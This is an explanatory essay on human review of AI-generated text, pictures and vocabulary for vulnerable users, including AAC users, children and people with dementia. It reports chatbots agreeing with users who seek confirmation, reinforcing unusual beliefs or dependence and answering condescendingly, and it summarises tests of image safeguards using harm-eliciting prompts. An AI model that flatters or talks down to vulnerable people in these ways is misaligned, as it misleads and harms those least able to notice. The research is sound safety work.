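# Human review of AI-generated content before vulnerable people use it

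## Who is protected, who reviews, and when review happens

Some people who use AI-generated text and pictures cannot easily judge them, including young children, people who speak through a device, people with dementia and people in a mental health crisis. One safeguard is human review, in which another person checks what the model has produced and approves, corrects or rejects it. The reviewer may be a therapist or parent who knows the user well, or a moderator who has never met the user. The review may happen before the user sees the content or only afterwards.

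A speech-language therapist might be preparing a communication board for a four-year-old girl who does not speak. The board is a grid of pictures, and the girl points at one to say the word it stands for. To make a picture for "football", the therapist types "a boy playing football" into Symbol Creator AI, a tool from the symbol library Global Symbols that can save a generated picture straight onto a board. Draffan (2025), in *Symbol Creator AI Beta Testing and Prompt Hints*, warns users that the model may produce "some really odd images", so the therapist checks the picture before saving it. If it shows a crowd, three players and a dog, she removes the extra figures or generates another picture, and the girl never sees the first one.

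Therapists often catch faults that another adult glancing at the material would miss. *Digital Harf* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates therapy materials for Arabic-speaking autistic children, including scenes for a child to describe aloud. Nine speech-language pathologists judged 27 items straight from the system, and 219 of their 243 verdicts were favourable. An automatic panel had already scored the scenes for clarity, child-friendliness and cultural fit, but the therapists still objected to cluttered backgrounds and to actions that a child could not read at a glance. One pointed out that honey extraction, though authentic to the region, meant little to the city children seen in clinics.

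### Vulnerability as a situation

A vulnerable user is a person who, in a given situation, is less able than most to notice a faulty output, reject it or recover from it. This definition depends on the situation, whereas an older approach, common in research ethics and consumer protection, lists vulnerable populations and attaches special rules to each. In Edinburgh Law School's interview *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), the bioethicist Florencia Luna objects that such lists label groups, such as old people and pregnant women, as vulnerable. Luna prefers to speak of layers of vulnerability. A person is vulnerable to something under certain conditions, and a layer can be removed when those conditions change.

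Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply this argument to chatbots. They imagine a user who is 78, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for older adults, the chronically ill and the isolated conflict, a system that works from a list of vulnerable groups must apply either the strictest rule or the first one it matched. Such a system also classifies users at registration, but someone who was coping in January may not be in March, after a diagnosis or a divorce. They propose considering four things together: the user's condition, the content of the exchange, the pattern developing in the relationship, and the setting. The setting includes whether any human oversees the exchange, so on this view the presence of a reviewer affects how dangerous a situation is.

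Lists of vulnerable groups still have some use. Xu and colleagues keep group membership as a reason to raise the starting level of protection, mainly because of children, whose main risk may never show in anything they type. Schools and clinics also have to decide who gets a reviewer before any conversation has provided evidence. Starting from groups seems sensible, as long as staff can remove review for someone who doesn't need it and add it for someone who isn't on any list.

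### What makes an output hard to check

People check an output by comparing it with what they already know, and a child learning first words has little to compare it with. In *Helping or Homogenizing?*, Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues (2025) tested AI-suggested vocabulary on a fictional but typical case, an autistic boy of seven who understands about 25 words and uses about 10 unprompted. If a display says "car" when he touches a truck, he has no reason to suspect a mistake and will take that to be what the word means. Older children can read a chatbot's answer and may catch a wrong date, but Xu and colleagues point out that a companion chatbot can gradually shape what a child expects of a relationship before the child is able to question those expectations. Because the child doesn't notice anything wrong, the child doesn't complain.

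People who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) rely on methods that supplement or replace speech. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, a guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), covers manual signs, picture and letter boards, and devices that speak messages the user selects by touch, eye movement or switch. The guide cites an estimate that about 97 million people worldwide might benefit from AAC. They range from toddlers to adults whose language is intact but whose muscles no longer produce speech, as in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS).

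Some vulnerable users have trouble noticing problems in generated text. In *Let's Look Before We Leap*, a handout from the augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) company AssistiveWare, Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) observe that people who use a language model to write for them still need to be able to edit the result, and that schools do not consistently teach AAC users to read and write. They expect generated messages to mainly benefit fully literate people with severe motor disabilities, for whom checking takes less effort than typing.

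Even those users need a long time to reject and correct an output. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade et al., 2026) puts speech at over 150 words a minute and cites rates as low as two for text-based AAC. At those rates, a ten-word correction takes a speaker about four seconds and a slow AAC user five minutes. The conversation has usually moved on by then, so a user may well accept a suggestion they can see is wrong.

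In *Robust Multilingual Text-to-Pictogram Mapping for Scalable Reading Rehabilitation* (2026), software attached pictograms to the key words of *Le Petit Prince* for people who struggle to read. Speech therapists and special educators audited a sample of 200 sentences, because readers who need a pictogram to understand a word cannot tell whether the pictogram is correct.

Cognitive impairment may damage the ability a person needs to check an answer. Suppose a man with dementia asks a chatbot whether to take his evening tablet because he cannot remember whether he has already had it. He has nothing to check the reply against. He may also forget that he received the advice, so nobody can later trace a mistake back to it. Xu and colleagues warn that people in this position often ask for confirmation of something they already suspect, and that models tend to agree. This group overlaps with people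 in the United Kingdom who could benefit from AAC, among whom dementia is the most common diagnosis, at 23 per cent in a study that ASHA cites.

A person in mental distress may have an excellent memory and a wide vocabulary and still struggle to notice a fault in a chatbot's reply, because the faulty reply is the one they want to hear. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users to study how this risk varies. It hypothesises that a chatbot may reinforce unusual beliefs in a user prone to psychosis and deepen emotional dependence in one with insecure attachment. In its experiments, the effect of a user's profile differed between chatbots, so a reviewer cannot assume that a chatbot that behaves well with one kind of user will behave well with another. Simulated users are a limited guide to real ones, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study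 of actual conversations, found severely vulnerable people turning to AI in moments of crisis. More of them had robust support around them than had lost it, so many had someone who might have helped but was not part of the conversation.

Distress also makes the reviewer's job harder. In the cases that most worry Xu and colleagues, each reply was fluent and kind, but the sequence of replies caused harm. A reviewer who checks replies one at a time could approve them all.

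### Partners and moderators

A communication partner is anyone who regularly communicates with and supports a person with communication difficulties, such as a relative, carer, teacher or therapist. Partners are well suited to reviewing AI output because they know things that the output doesn't include. ASHA notes that family members can often describe ways a person already communicates that a clinician doesn't see in an assessment.

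In Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the use of Generative AI to Support Automated Just-in-Time Programming*, five experts discussed vocabulary that a model had generated for children's displays. Four of them worried that it would miss the context a partner and a child share, especially about family and culture. In a 2025 experiment by the same group, sixteen trainee speech-language pathologists could keep, edit or delete the words that a model proposed for a photograph. They made only eight edits, some of which replaced a general word such as "boy" with a child's name. About four-fifths of the words they added were personal to the child. The trainees had read these details in a case description, but a parent would already know them.

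A professional moderator who does not know the user would approve "boy", which is correct by any general standard. Moderators work from a policy and the text itself. They can recognise a reference to suicide or a dangerous dose, perhaps more reliably than an anxious relative, and a company can schedule them to work at three in the morning. An adult may also prefer a stranger to a parent as the reader of a message about sex or money. But moderators cannot tell whether a sentence is true of a particular user or usual for them.

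A reviewer's role depends on their relationship to the user rather than their job title. The therapists who assessed *Digital Harf* were clinicians, but they judged each item for Arabic-speaking autistic children in general, so their role was closer to a moderator's. Users can sometimes be reviewers themselves, and may be the best judges of one kind of output even when they cannot check another. Banes, in *Why the "Human in the Loop" Is Critical*, an essay for Global Symbols, wants AAC users to review their own symbols wherever possible, and gives "that does not mean school" as an example of the feedback a designer needs. In *Identification and Applications of Key Elements in the Development of Pictorial Support*, a person with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, called the pictures on offer "childish" and said they looked like something for a three-year-old.

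### One message, three timings

Suppose the chatbot tells the man who can't remember whether he took his tablet, "If you are not sure, take one now." He took one an hour ago, and a double dose of this medicine is dangerous.

Under pre-delivery review, a person approves, edits or rejects an output before the user receives it. Suppose a man asks an AI system whether he has taken his tablet, and the answer goes first to his daughter's phone. She gave him the tablet herself, so she replaces the answer with "You had it at six", and he sees only her version. The weakness of this approach is delay. If she is driving when he asks, he has to wait, and he may give up and take a second tablet.

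Review can cause very little delay when the task is narrow and an adult is already in the room. In *The Use of a Visual Scene Display for the Acquisition of Manding*, Lorah, Raley and colleagues (2026) taught three preschool children to request things with a tablet. An adult photographed an object, such as crayons, and a model proposed words within about two seconds. The adult then chose a word and marked the spot on the photograph that would speak it. Only then could the child touch the spot to make the request. The whole sequence took about three seconds, but the researchers still wondered whether a child's interest might have shifted in that time. The model identified every object correctly, so the adult was mostly choosing words rather than catching mistakes.

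In flag-triggered review, software selects some outputs or conversations, and a person reviews only those. For example, a filter detects a medicine and an instruction to take it, and sends the answer to a moderator. The moderator does not know about the tablet at six, but can see that the advice is unsafe for anyone with a poor memory and replace it with a pharmacist's number. This helps in time only if the system holds the answer until the moderator has reviewed it, and some systems deliver the answer and raise an alert instead. If the man had asked about "the white one" and the chatbot had replied "yes, go ahead", the filter might not have flagged the answer for review.

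Under post-delivery review, a person reads outputs after the user has received them and follows up to correct errors. The man gets his answer at once, and his daughter reads the conversation the next morning, telephones him and calls the doctor. That would be soon enough to correct a wrong date in a history lesson, but it is too late for a mistake about the tablet. One advantage over approving replies individually is that she sees the whole exchange and may notice that he has asked the same question five evenings in a row.

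A service can combine these arrangements. All of them depend on the reviewer noticing faults, which reviewers often fail to do.

### Content addressed to the user, and content spoken in the user's name

Most of what chatbots produce is addressed to the user, including the answer about the tablet, tutoring and bedtime stories. A reviewer of such content checks whether it is correct and safe, and whether this user will understand it. The evidence is available to others, in a pill box or a textbook, so a well-informed reviewer can sometimes know better than the user.

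AAC software also generates content that the user speaks. Suppose a visitor asks a woman with ALS how she is, and her device offers "I'm fine, thank you". The sentence is polite, harmless and grammatical, but if she is in pain it is false, and the visitor will take it as her own report. Checking it against a policy or textbook won't reveal the error, because the standard is what she meant to say. Zisk and Niemeijer explain that models are prone to this error because they produce what is statistically likely, while AAC users often want to say something unlikely. *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)* (Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller, 2024) reports that AAC community members consulted at a British conference raised the need for users to have authentic authorship of what a system generates.

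Careful review can also harm people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). A husband who blocks "go away" because it is rude spares the visitor's feelings but keeps his wife from saying what she wants to say. The more a partner corrects, the less certain it is whose message the listener hears. Frisch and colleagues describe a reversal of the usual roles that some AAC users may prefer, in which a familiar partner makes suggestions and the user makes the final choice.

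Some content belongs to both kinds. In the preschool study, the adult attached the word "crayons" to a photograph. The display showed the child the word, and a moment later the device spoke it as the child's request. Whoever approves a display's vocabulary is checking what the child will learn and also deciding what the child can ask for.

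## The case for putting a person between the model and the user

The argument for human review has four premises:

1. Faulty outputs remain after automatic filtering.
2. The user is poorly placed to catch them.
3. A reviewer can catch enough of them.
4. The harm avoided exceeds the cost in delay and in control over the user.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that filters leave faults behind requires counting the faults in what people receive, preferably after ordinary requests rather than attempts to provoke bad output. The claim about users requires comparing what they notice with what another person would notice. The claim about reviewers requires detection rates (the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer notices and adequately corrects) from people working at normal speed. The last premise requires estimating both the harm and the burden of review for the same output,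 since a minute's delay hardly matters for a worksheet but can ruin a conversation.

A reviewer can help only when a fault gets past the filters and the user would miss it. If two outputs in a hundred are faulty and users catch half of those, even a perfect reviewer can improve only one output in a hundred. Showing that models make mistakes is therefore not enough to justify review. The case has to start with how well filters and users already catch those mistakes.

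### Four kinds of fault

Some outputs are false or dangerous. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft test of how models treat disabled people, describes an answer that told a blind cook to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Accurate advice can also be dangerous. A person who felt unsafe leaving the house asked for everything that could go wrong outdoors, and got a thorough list that made their anxiety worse.

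Other content would be acceptable for most people but does not suit a particular user's age, development or culture. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 20 disabled people. One participant, who runs an annual youth conference, asked ChatGPT for captions and got slang that she thought would offend Black teenagers.

A device that speaks for a user may misstate what the user means. In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) typed a friend's half of a chat into ChatGPT and let it reply as a communication aid might, with no input from any user. The friend proposed a pub crawl with a quiz, and the model replied that it sounded like a great time. A real friend would have taken that as a yes, though the user might hate pubs. The researchers consider it ethically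 important whether the user understands and chooses a generated message or does not know what the device is saying.

Finally, the tone or pacing of an answer can make the user give up, even when the answer is correct. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults about chatbots. One participant with multiple sclerosis and a related anxiety disorder asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs colleagues not to criticise, and it answered that feedback is how people learn. The participant found the answer relevant but ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and has since cut back on using chatbots. Pacing faults include very long answers and inconsistent formatting. Kim and colleagues call these "digital strain" because they overload people who process information differently.

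### What gets past the filters

Companies can screen a request before the model processes it and check the output before the user sees it. Chu, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images*, measured how well this works for pictures. In May 2025 they sent 100 requests to each of ten image applications, asking for pictures that, for example, made vaping look healthy or drinking in pregnancy look safe. Two researchers judged each result independently, and a third settled disagreements. ChatGPT 4o produced no harmful images, Adobe Firefly produced 9, Gemini 64 and Reve 98. In a smaller test of video, 26 of 50 requests to OpenAI's Sora and 15 of 50 to Google's Flow produced harmful clips.

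The range across products is more useful than the overall figure of 52 per cent, because it means a school cannot infer how one product behaves from another. ChatGPT produced no harmful images while still producing an image for every harmless control request. Recraft did badly on both kinds of request, producing 53 harmful images and failing to answer 16 of 100 harmless requests.

However, the researchers wrote their prompts to elicit harm. A therapist who asks for a picture of a boy playing football is not trying to do that, and the study does not measure how often a request like hers produces a harmful image. The study is more relevant to a fifteen-year-old who asks for a picture of cool teenagers smoking, because then the vulnerable user makes the request.

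*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), is a better guide for innocent requests. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best reached 92.

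These figures probably overstate the error rate in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Even at a low error rate, though, a child who depends on many outputs is likely to encounter some mistakes. Software that labelled 40 photographs with 97 per cent accuracy would get about one wrong.

The errors were also scattered, which makes spot checks unreliable. When one of the 12 strongest models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. A therapist who checked three similar items could easily find nothing wrong and miss the error in the fourth. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Software that labels photographs for a child's display also needs to read images correctly.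 More reasoning time did little to help with images. On one Google model, raising the effort setting from low to high added 42 percentage points to the consistency score in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

The image study included requests for pictures that mocked overweight people, but neither study tested whether innocent questions draw prejudiced or condescending answers. Kim and colleagues tested this with 175 prompts, three models and evaluators who had personal experience of disability. About one in seven of the innocent questions drew a harmful answer. Across all the prompts, the most common fault was stereotyping, which filters built to detect slurs and threats do not flag. The three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, are not among today's strongest. The evaluators also disagreed about 27 per cent of the answers, and on pity they agreed barely more often than chance would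 predict. Another panel might have produced a different rate, and two human reviewers might well disagree about whether the same reply is condescending.

An answer can also be condescending because of what it leaves out. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) put 500 specialist questions to five openly available models, with and without a mention of the user's disability. When a question about the Higgs boson followed the words "I am blind and use a screen reader", one model dropped the equations and wrote about ripples in an invisible medium. Screen readers can read out properly formatted mathematics, so the user's blindness was no reason to remove the equations.

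The study's main index measures only lost content, so ordinary variation between two answers will inflate it. But the reading level, which could have moved either way, fell by almost a full school grade. Raters who knew the subjects also preferred the answers given without any mention of disability.

A better filter may be able to catch insulting wording, but the Higgs answer contained none. To detect that anything was missing from that answer, a filter would need data on what other users receive. The evidence on wording is mixed. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) found that AI models gave comments aimed at disabled people lower toxicity ratings than disabled people did. A more recent study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), showed disabled participants two sets of notes on ableist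 language, one by trained members of the disability community and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants agreed with both equally but preferred GPT-4o's.

So faults get through, including in response to innocent requests. It is much less clear how often they reach people who cannot recognise them, because these studies tested models with researchers' prompts and did not follow vulnerable users.

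### What users can catch for themselves

A user's ability to catch faults depends heavily on literacy. Fluent readers can check generated text, but Zisk and Niemeijer compare emerging readers to people using a calculator without knowing arithmetic. The tool lets them skip the skills they would need to notice a wrong result. Zisk and Niemeijer also doubt that using AI will teach those skills, so a child who relies on generated sentences may still need a reviewer later.

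People who can check AI text do not always do so. Zisk and Niemeijer point out that people without disabilities also use it unchecked, even in academic publishing. They still think that independent AAC users should decide on the trade-offs for themselves, as other adults do. On that view, a fluent user's occasional carelessness does not justify imposing a reviewer.

AAC users and the people around them have raised related concerns. In the 2024 conference consultation by Griffiths and colleagues, participants discussed using AI to generate new language and to speed up communication. They saw many possible benefits but worried about authorship and about bias in language models. They broadly supported a code of practice, though they asked how it would be designed and what it should contain.

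This is evidence that the community takes the authorship problem seriously, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could spot a faulty message. People who choose to attend a conference session on AI may also be better informed than most AAC users. Support for a code of practice doesn't imply support for a reviewer, because a code could instead require devices to show which words the user chose and which the model added.

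Johnson and colleagues argue that the users who find it hardest to check a chatbot's answers are the most exposed to its errors. Someone with a memory impairment, for instance, may lose track of which answers they have already verified. Several participants had arranged their own review. A blind man asks a sighted person to check important results, and another participant asks her doctor the same question she asked the chatbot and compares the answers.

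These participants knew when they needed help and whom to ask. Someone else has to start the review for people who don't know this, such as a four-year-old or a man who has forgotten that he asked the question.

The wording of an answer is little help in deciding what to check. Most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* gave the reader no warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39 per cent of the questions they failed, Google's on 14 per cent and OpenAI's on 7 per cent.

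Faults of tone are different, because the user may notice them at once and still be hurt. The disabled people who helped to design *DisaBench* could recognise and dismiss some bad answers, but just reading others was harmful. The participant with multiple sclerosis knew exactly what was wrong with the reply about feedback. A later correction would not have undone the harm, so only a check before delivery could have helped.

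### Whether better models will make review unnecessary

An engineer could accept all of this and still regard human review as temporary. ChatGPT's score of zero shows that one company could already block requests that another company's product almost always fulfilled. On *Humanity's First Exam*, people working alone without tools answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model may introduce mistakes, such as blocking or rewriting an output that would have served the user well. If models keep improving, review will prevent fewer faults each year but cause the same delays.

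One reason to have a person check a model's output is that people and models tend to fail on different things. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question people found hardest were often the easiest for models, and the reverse. People did best on pictures, where models did worst. A second checker can be useful even if it is less accurate overall, as long as it makes different mistakes. But this advantage would shrink as models got better at reading images.

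A more durable reply is that an output's suitability depends on who receives it. For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had another model score its safety from 1 to 7. The advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the scoring model had no information about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, with problems such as debt, isolation or chronic illness.

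The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to the question, so that the model could consider them when giving advice. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the users. It made no significant difference whether the facts were those professionals considered most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to share.

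No human experts checked the scores, so their exact size is uncertain. The study is also hard to use as a defense of human review, because the judge that detected the danger was a model that needed information about the user to do so. An automatic filter with the same profile might have caught the same problems, so the engineer can reply that assistants should simply remember more about their users.

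Current assistants do remember what users tell them, but they sometimes ignore it or apply it when it doesn't fit. Five of the 12 people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed said that an assistant had ignored a physical limitation they had told it about. When one of them, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, mentioned feeling unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. The same person had once mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. The assistant now ends every reminder to drink water with advice to have them loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. Later models may well fix these failures of reasoning.

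Other gaps would remain even if the reasoning were perfect. Some people don't want a company to store the relevant facts, and one blind participant would not want anything medical saved. A profile may also be wrong, particularly if someone else wrote it. If a carer wrongly enters that a woman loves Marvel Comics, her device may announce that she is a huge fan, and a filter that relies on the same profile won't catch the mistake. Much of what a partner knows has also never been written down. A filter could learn from a pill dispenser's log that the man with dementia had already taken his tablet, but the log would not show that he has seemed more confused than usual since lunch, which his daughter could report.

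This reply therefore gives much more support to review by people who know the user than to review by a moderator who sees only the text. The case for moderators depends mainly on what filters currently miss, so it will weaken as filters improve.

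## Checking symbols, pictures and vocabulary before they enter a communication aid

A therapist who builds a communication board on Tuesday for a session on Friday has time to compare pictures, ask a colleague and try the board out, whereas in a live conversation she would have only seconds. These checks matter because a child may press the same wrong picture every day for years.

She may not need to generate anything. ARASAAC, a free library that families and professionals already use, holds 13,709 pictograms. *Robust Multilingual Text-to-Pictogram Mapping for Scalable Reading Rehabilitation* describes a project that illustrated *Le Petit Prince*. The project first tried generated pictograms, but switched to ARASAAC because the generated ones varied in style, were unclear in meaning and risked overloading readers.

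Generating symbols with AI helps most where a library has gaps. Draffan, Banes and Ding (2024) report in *Symbol Builder for Autocreation of Images for Alternative and Augmentative Communication* that in many developing countries the available symbols reflect other languages and cultures, and few people have the money or support to draw local ones. Legal words are another gap, because they can mean something quite different in court than at home. Global Symbols (2025) generated a collection of legal symbols and put it online for comment, warning that some might not be suitable.

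### A symbol for "pain"

Banes proposes a workflow in which AI generates several candidate symbols. People then check them against AAC design criteria and for cultural and linguistic fit, assess their accessibility, test them with users and give final approval. Banes lists "pain" among the concepts that need careful human review, because the symbol has to help someone communicate where and how they hurt.

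Suppose a therapist at a children's hospital in Nairobi asks an image model for "a child in pain" and gets four pictures. The first shows a boy crying in a hospital bed, surrounded by toys and equipment. The second shows a girl holding her stomach. The third is a realistic close-up of a bleeding knee, and the fourth is a plain figure with a red burst on one arm and the word "OUCH" above it.

She starts with the design. Global Symbols' *AAC Symbol Design Guidelines* recommend uncluttered pictures with clear black outlines and a meaning people can guess. She rejects the boy in bed because the equipment distracts from him and his tears could just as easily mean "sad", and the knee because it is frightening and looks like "blood". The girl holding her stomach is well drawn, but a child with earache would have to press a picture of a stomach ache, so the therapist saves it as "tummy ache" instead.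 She accepts the figure with the burst but removes "OUCH", because the guidelines advise against words inside a symbol, which cause trouble when someone translates the board.

A nurse can tell from this symbol that something hurts but not where, so she makes more versions, with the burst on the ear, the stomach or the leg. Global Symbols (2025) has an editor for combining pictures in this way and gives the example of a clock and tablets for "medicine time".

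Next she checks culture and language. The figure has pale skin, although most of her patients do not. *GenAI for AAC symbol development* (Draffan, 2025) warns that safety filters sometimes lighten or block darker skin. A better prompt may not help, so she recolours the figure by hand. She has labelled the Swahili version *maumivu*, the noun for pain. A nurse tells her that a small child would say *inauma*, "it hurts", and she changes the label.

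A therapist who spoke only English could not have made that correction alone. According to a figure cited in *Exploring AI-Based Support in Speech-Language Pathology for Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Children* (Lewis, Dangol and colleagues, 2025), 91.7 per cent of American speech-language pathologists speak only one language, mostly English. Many of them would need a second person for this step.

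To check accessibility, she prints the board in black and white. The red burst turns into a grey smudge on a grey sleeve, so she gives the burst a jagged black outline. One child on the ward has cortical visual impairment, which means the brain has trouble interpreting what the eyes see. For that child, she makes a version with a few bright lines on a black background.

She then covers the label and asks several children who use AAC what the picture means. Two think it means "hot". None of the adults had noticed that it could be read this way, because they knew what the picture was for. She adds a hand clutching the sore arm and tests the picture again. Recognising "pain" in a test is still easier than using the symbol when something hurts, so staff need to keep watching once the board is in use. Banes points out that users who cannot explain a problem may show it by avoiding a symbol or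 confusing it with another.

A forum can give new symbols final approval by vote. Global Symbols' *2g. Voting on Newly Designed Symbols* describes one that considers up to 30 symbols at a time. AAC users can vote with gestures or with signs in a grid. Other members score each symbol from 1 to 5 on their immediate reaction, its match to the word, its colour contrast and its cultural sensitivity. Symbols that score below a set level, such as 3.5, can go back for redesign. If the forum simply averages the four scores, a symbol with three fives and a one for cultural sensitivity gets a 4 and passes. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent that.

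A symbol for "stop" must be as clear to carers as it is to the child. The model might offer a red road sign, a raised palm and a boy standing still. The road sign means little to a child who has never been taught about traffic, and the palm could mean "hello". Someone being washed or fed may need this symbol to refuse, and Banes considers "no" and "stop" potentially vital for safeguarding and personal autonomy. If carers read the picture as "finished", they may think the person is satisfied when the person is objecting. The reviewer should reject any candidate that carers misread in this way, even if the child likes it.

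Few therapists could do all this for every word on one child's board. Banes argues that the workflow keeps the efficiency of AI, but gives no timings. The full process is easier to justify for a shared library, where reviewers do the work once and people who never met them will download the result. Draffan, Banes and Ding describe this process for Symbol Builder, where someone edits or accepts the generated picture, and then AAC users and communication partners from the relevant culture vote on it before publication.

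### What image models get wrong

How many images a reviewer has to reject depends on the model. Pierce (2023), in *AI-Generated Images for Speech Pathology*, tested DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, on material for people with aphasia. Pierce randomly selected 80 nouns, 80 verbs and 40 sentences from aphasia assessments and therapy software. He entered up to six prompts for each word or sentence, stopping when he judged that a picture represented it.

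DALL-E 2 had the most trouble with rare words and complex scenes. It often attached an adjective to the wrong noun or ignored a preposition, so "a ballerina runs behind a policeman" did not reliably produce a picture with the ballerina behind the policeman. Yet complex scenes are where a generator would be most useful, because a therapist can easily find a photograph of a glass of juice online but will struggle to find one of a cat chasing a dog. Some pictures that did represent their target still looked slightly wrong, and Pierce thought these flaws might distract or unsettle patients.

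Pierce was the only judge, and he knew each target before he saw the picture. A patient in a naming test has only the picture, so if it is ambiguous, the patient may give a reasonable answer that the therapist marks as a symptom of aphasia. A better check is to ask a colleague who has not read the prompt what the picture shows.

The test is now mainly of historical interest. Pierce noted that DALL-E and other generators had improved substantially soon after he ran it. No one seems to have published a repeat on a current model, but other tests cover some of the same weaknesses. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) tested six later models by requesting the word "RED" in blue letters on yellow blocks. Midjourney produced a red background, Jimeng wrote the word in black and Stable Diffusion 3 wrote it in red. DALL-E 3, the successor to Pierce's model, did best on such unusual scenes and followed the descriptions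 perfectly. So one of these failures had largely disappeared from the best model by early 2025, but a therapist using a different product would still have encountered it.

In *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility*, Dickenmann, Merzouki and colleagues (2026) retrained an old open model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on existing pictograms. They compared a few of its pictures by eye with those from Global Symbols' generator and from Nano Banana Pro, a general-purpose Google model. Nano Banana Pro occasionally varied in style or followed only part of an instruction. The retrained model lost faces and other details when a scene contained several people. The researchers present these pictures as illustrations, and there are too few to estimate an error rate.

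They also built an automatic score for how simple a pictogram looks. It runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of six measurements:

- few colours (25 per cent)
- few fine lines (20 per cent)
- one clear focus (15 per cent)
- contrast with the background (15 per cent)
- even outlines (15 per cent)
- a centred subject (10 per cent)

On 275 pictures from each model, retraining raised the average from 0.40 to 0.47.

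A reviewer could save time on the design step by using a score like this to discard cluttered pictures before anyone looks at them. But none of the six measurements concerns meaning, so a tidy drawing of a cat would score just as well under the label "dog". Dickenmann and colleagues measured the match between picture and prompt separately, with software called CLIP. CLIP scores are not a safe substitute for a reviewer either, since Souayed, Ebling and Gao (2025), in *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility*, found that they correlated only weakly with the judgements of accessibility experts.

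### Choosing words for a photograph

A visual scene display is a photograph with areas that each speak a word or phrase when touched. The photograph is real, so the reviewer checks the vocabulary.

Fontana de Vargas, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Co-Designing QuickPic* that therapists often spend a significant part of their workload programming communication aids. Over 17 months, the team worked with therapists and special education teachers on an app that generates a board of symbols from a photograph and lets the professional edit it. A busy therapist may not have time to make a board without such a tool, so a reviewer who is too strict could leave a child without the symbols to talk about an activity.

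When an app suggests a poor list of words for a photograph, it is sometimes better for the partner to take another picture than to correct the words. Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* discusses Click AAC, an earlier app that produces vocabulary from photographs, which 20 professionals tried in their work. The app had difficulty producing helpful vocabulary when the photographs did not represent the topic well.

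Zastudil and colleagues (2024) had thirteen speech-language pathologists and AAC researchers write words for photographs of play, storybook reading and past activities, and had OpenAI's GPT-4V do the same. Five experts then rated the lists from 1 to 5 without knowing that a model had written any of them. They generally preferred the human lists for play and GPT-4V's lists for storybooks and past activities.

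The clearest difference was in the purpose of the words. About 6 per cent of the human suggestions were for building relationships, compared with less than 1 per cent of the generated ones. People also suggested more sound effects, such as "vroom". A reviewer who checks a generated list word by word may find nothing to delete and still approve a list that gives the child little to say to a friend, so the reviewer also has to think about what is missing.

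In the interviews, four of the five experts worried that words unsuited to a child's stage of development could hold back the child's communication skills. The good ratings do not rule out this harm. A rater can judge whether a word fits a picture and a described child, but the harm would build up over months of use. Zastudil and colleagues did not determine how serious it would be.

In the 2025 experiment by Zastudil and colleagues, trainee speech-language pathologists reviewed such lists themselves. Each made two displays with the generative tool and two with Snap Scene, a commercial app without suggestions. Of the tool's 178 suggestions, the trainees kept 110 unchanged, deleted 60 and edited the rest. The median time per display was 63.5 seconds with the tool and 77 with Snap Scene, and the trainees felt more confident in the results when they used the tool.

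The quality of the displays was mixed:

| Measure | Snap Scene | With AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words per display | 3 | 5 |
| Displays with the recommended 2 to 4 words | 60.5% | 40.6% |
| Words about the people, activities or social interactions in the scene | 95.7% | 85.0% |
| Single words, which suit a beginner, rather than phrases | 78.7% | 91.5% |
| Words that build a relationship | 5.3% | 0.7% |

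By a rough estimate, the trainees deleted a little over half of the irrelevant suggestions. About 63 of the 178 suggestions had no direct connection with the people or activity in the photograph, and the trainees deleted about 34 of these. Some of the 63 may have been harmless, such as words for things in the background. The researchers deliberately did not tell the trainees how they would assess the displays. A reviewer with a short checklist might do better, and software could easily warn when someone adds a fifth word. Zastudil and colleagues suggest a similar automatic check against best practice, with an explanation of what to change.

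They also concluded that AI suggestions made the trainees' choices more alike. They used software that represents the meaning of words as numbers to measure how close each display was to the average of all the displays. They report average "similarity" scores of 0.39 with suggestions and 0.46 without. A higher similarity score normally means that displays are more alike, so these figures support the conclusion only if they are actually distances.

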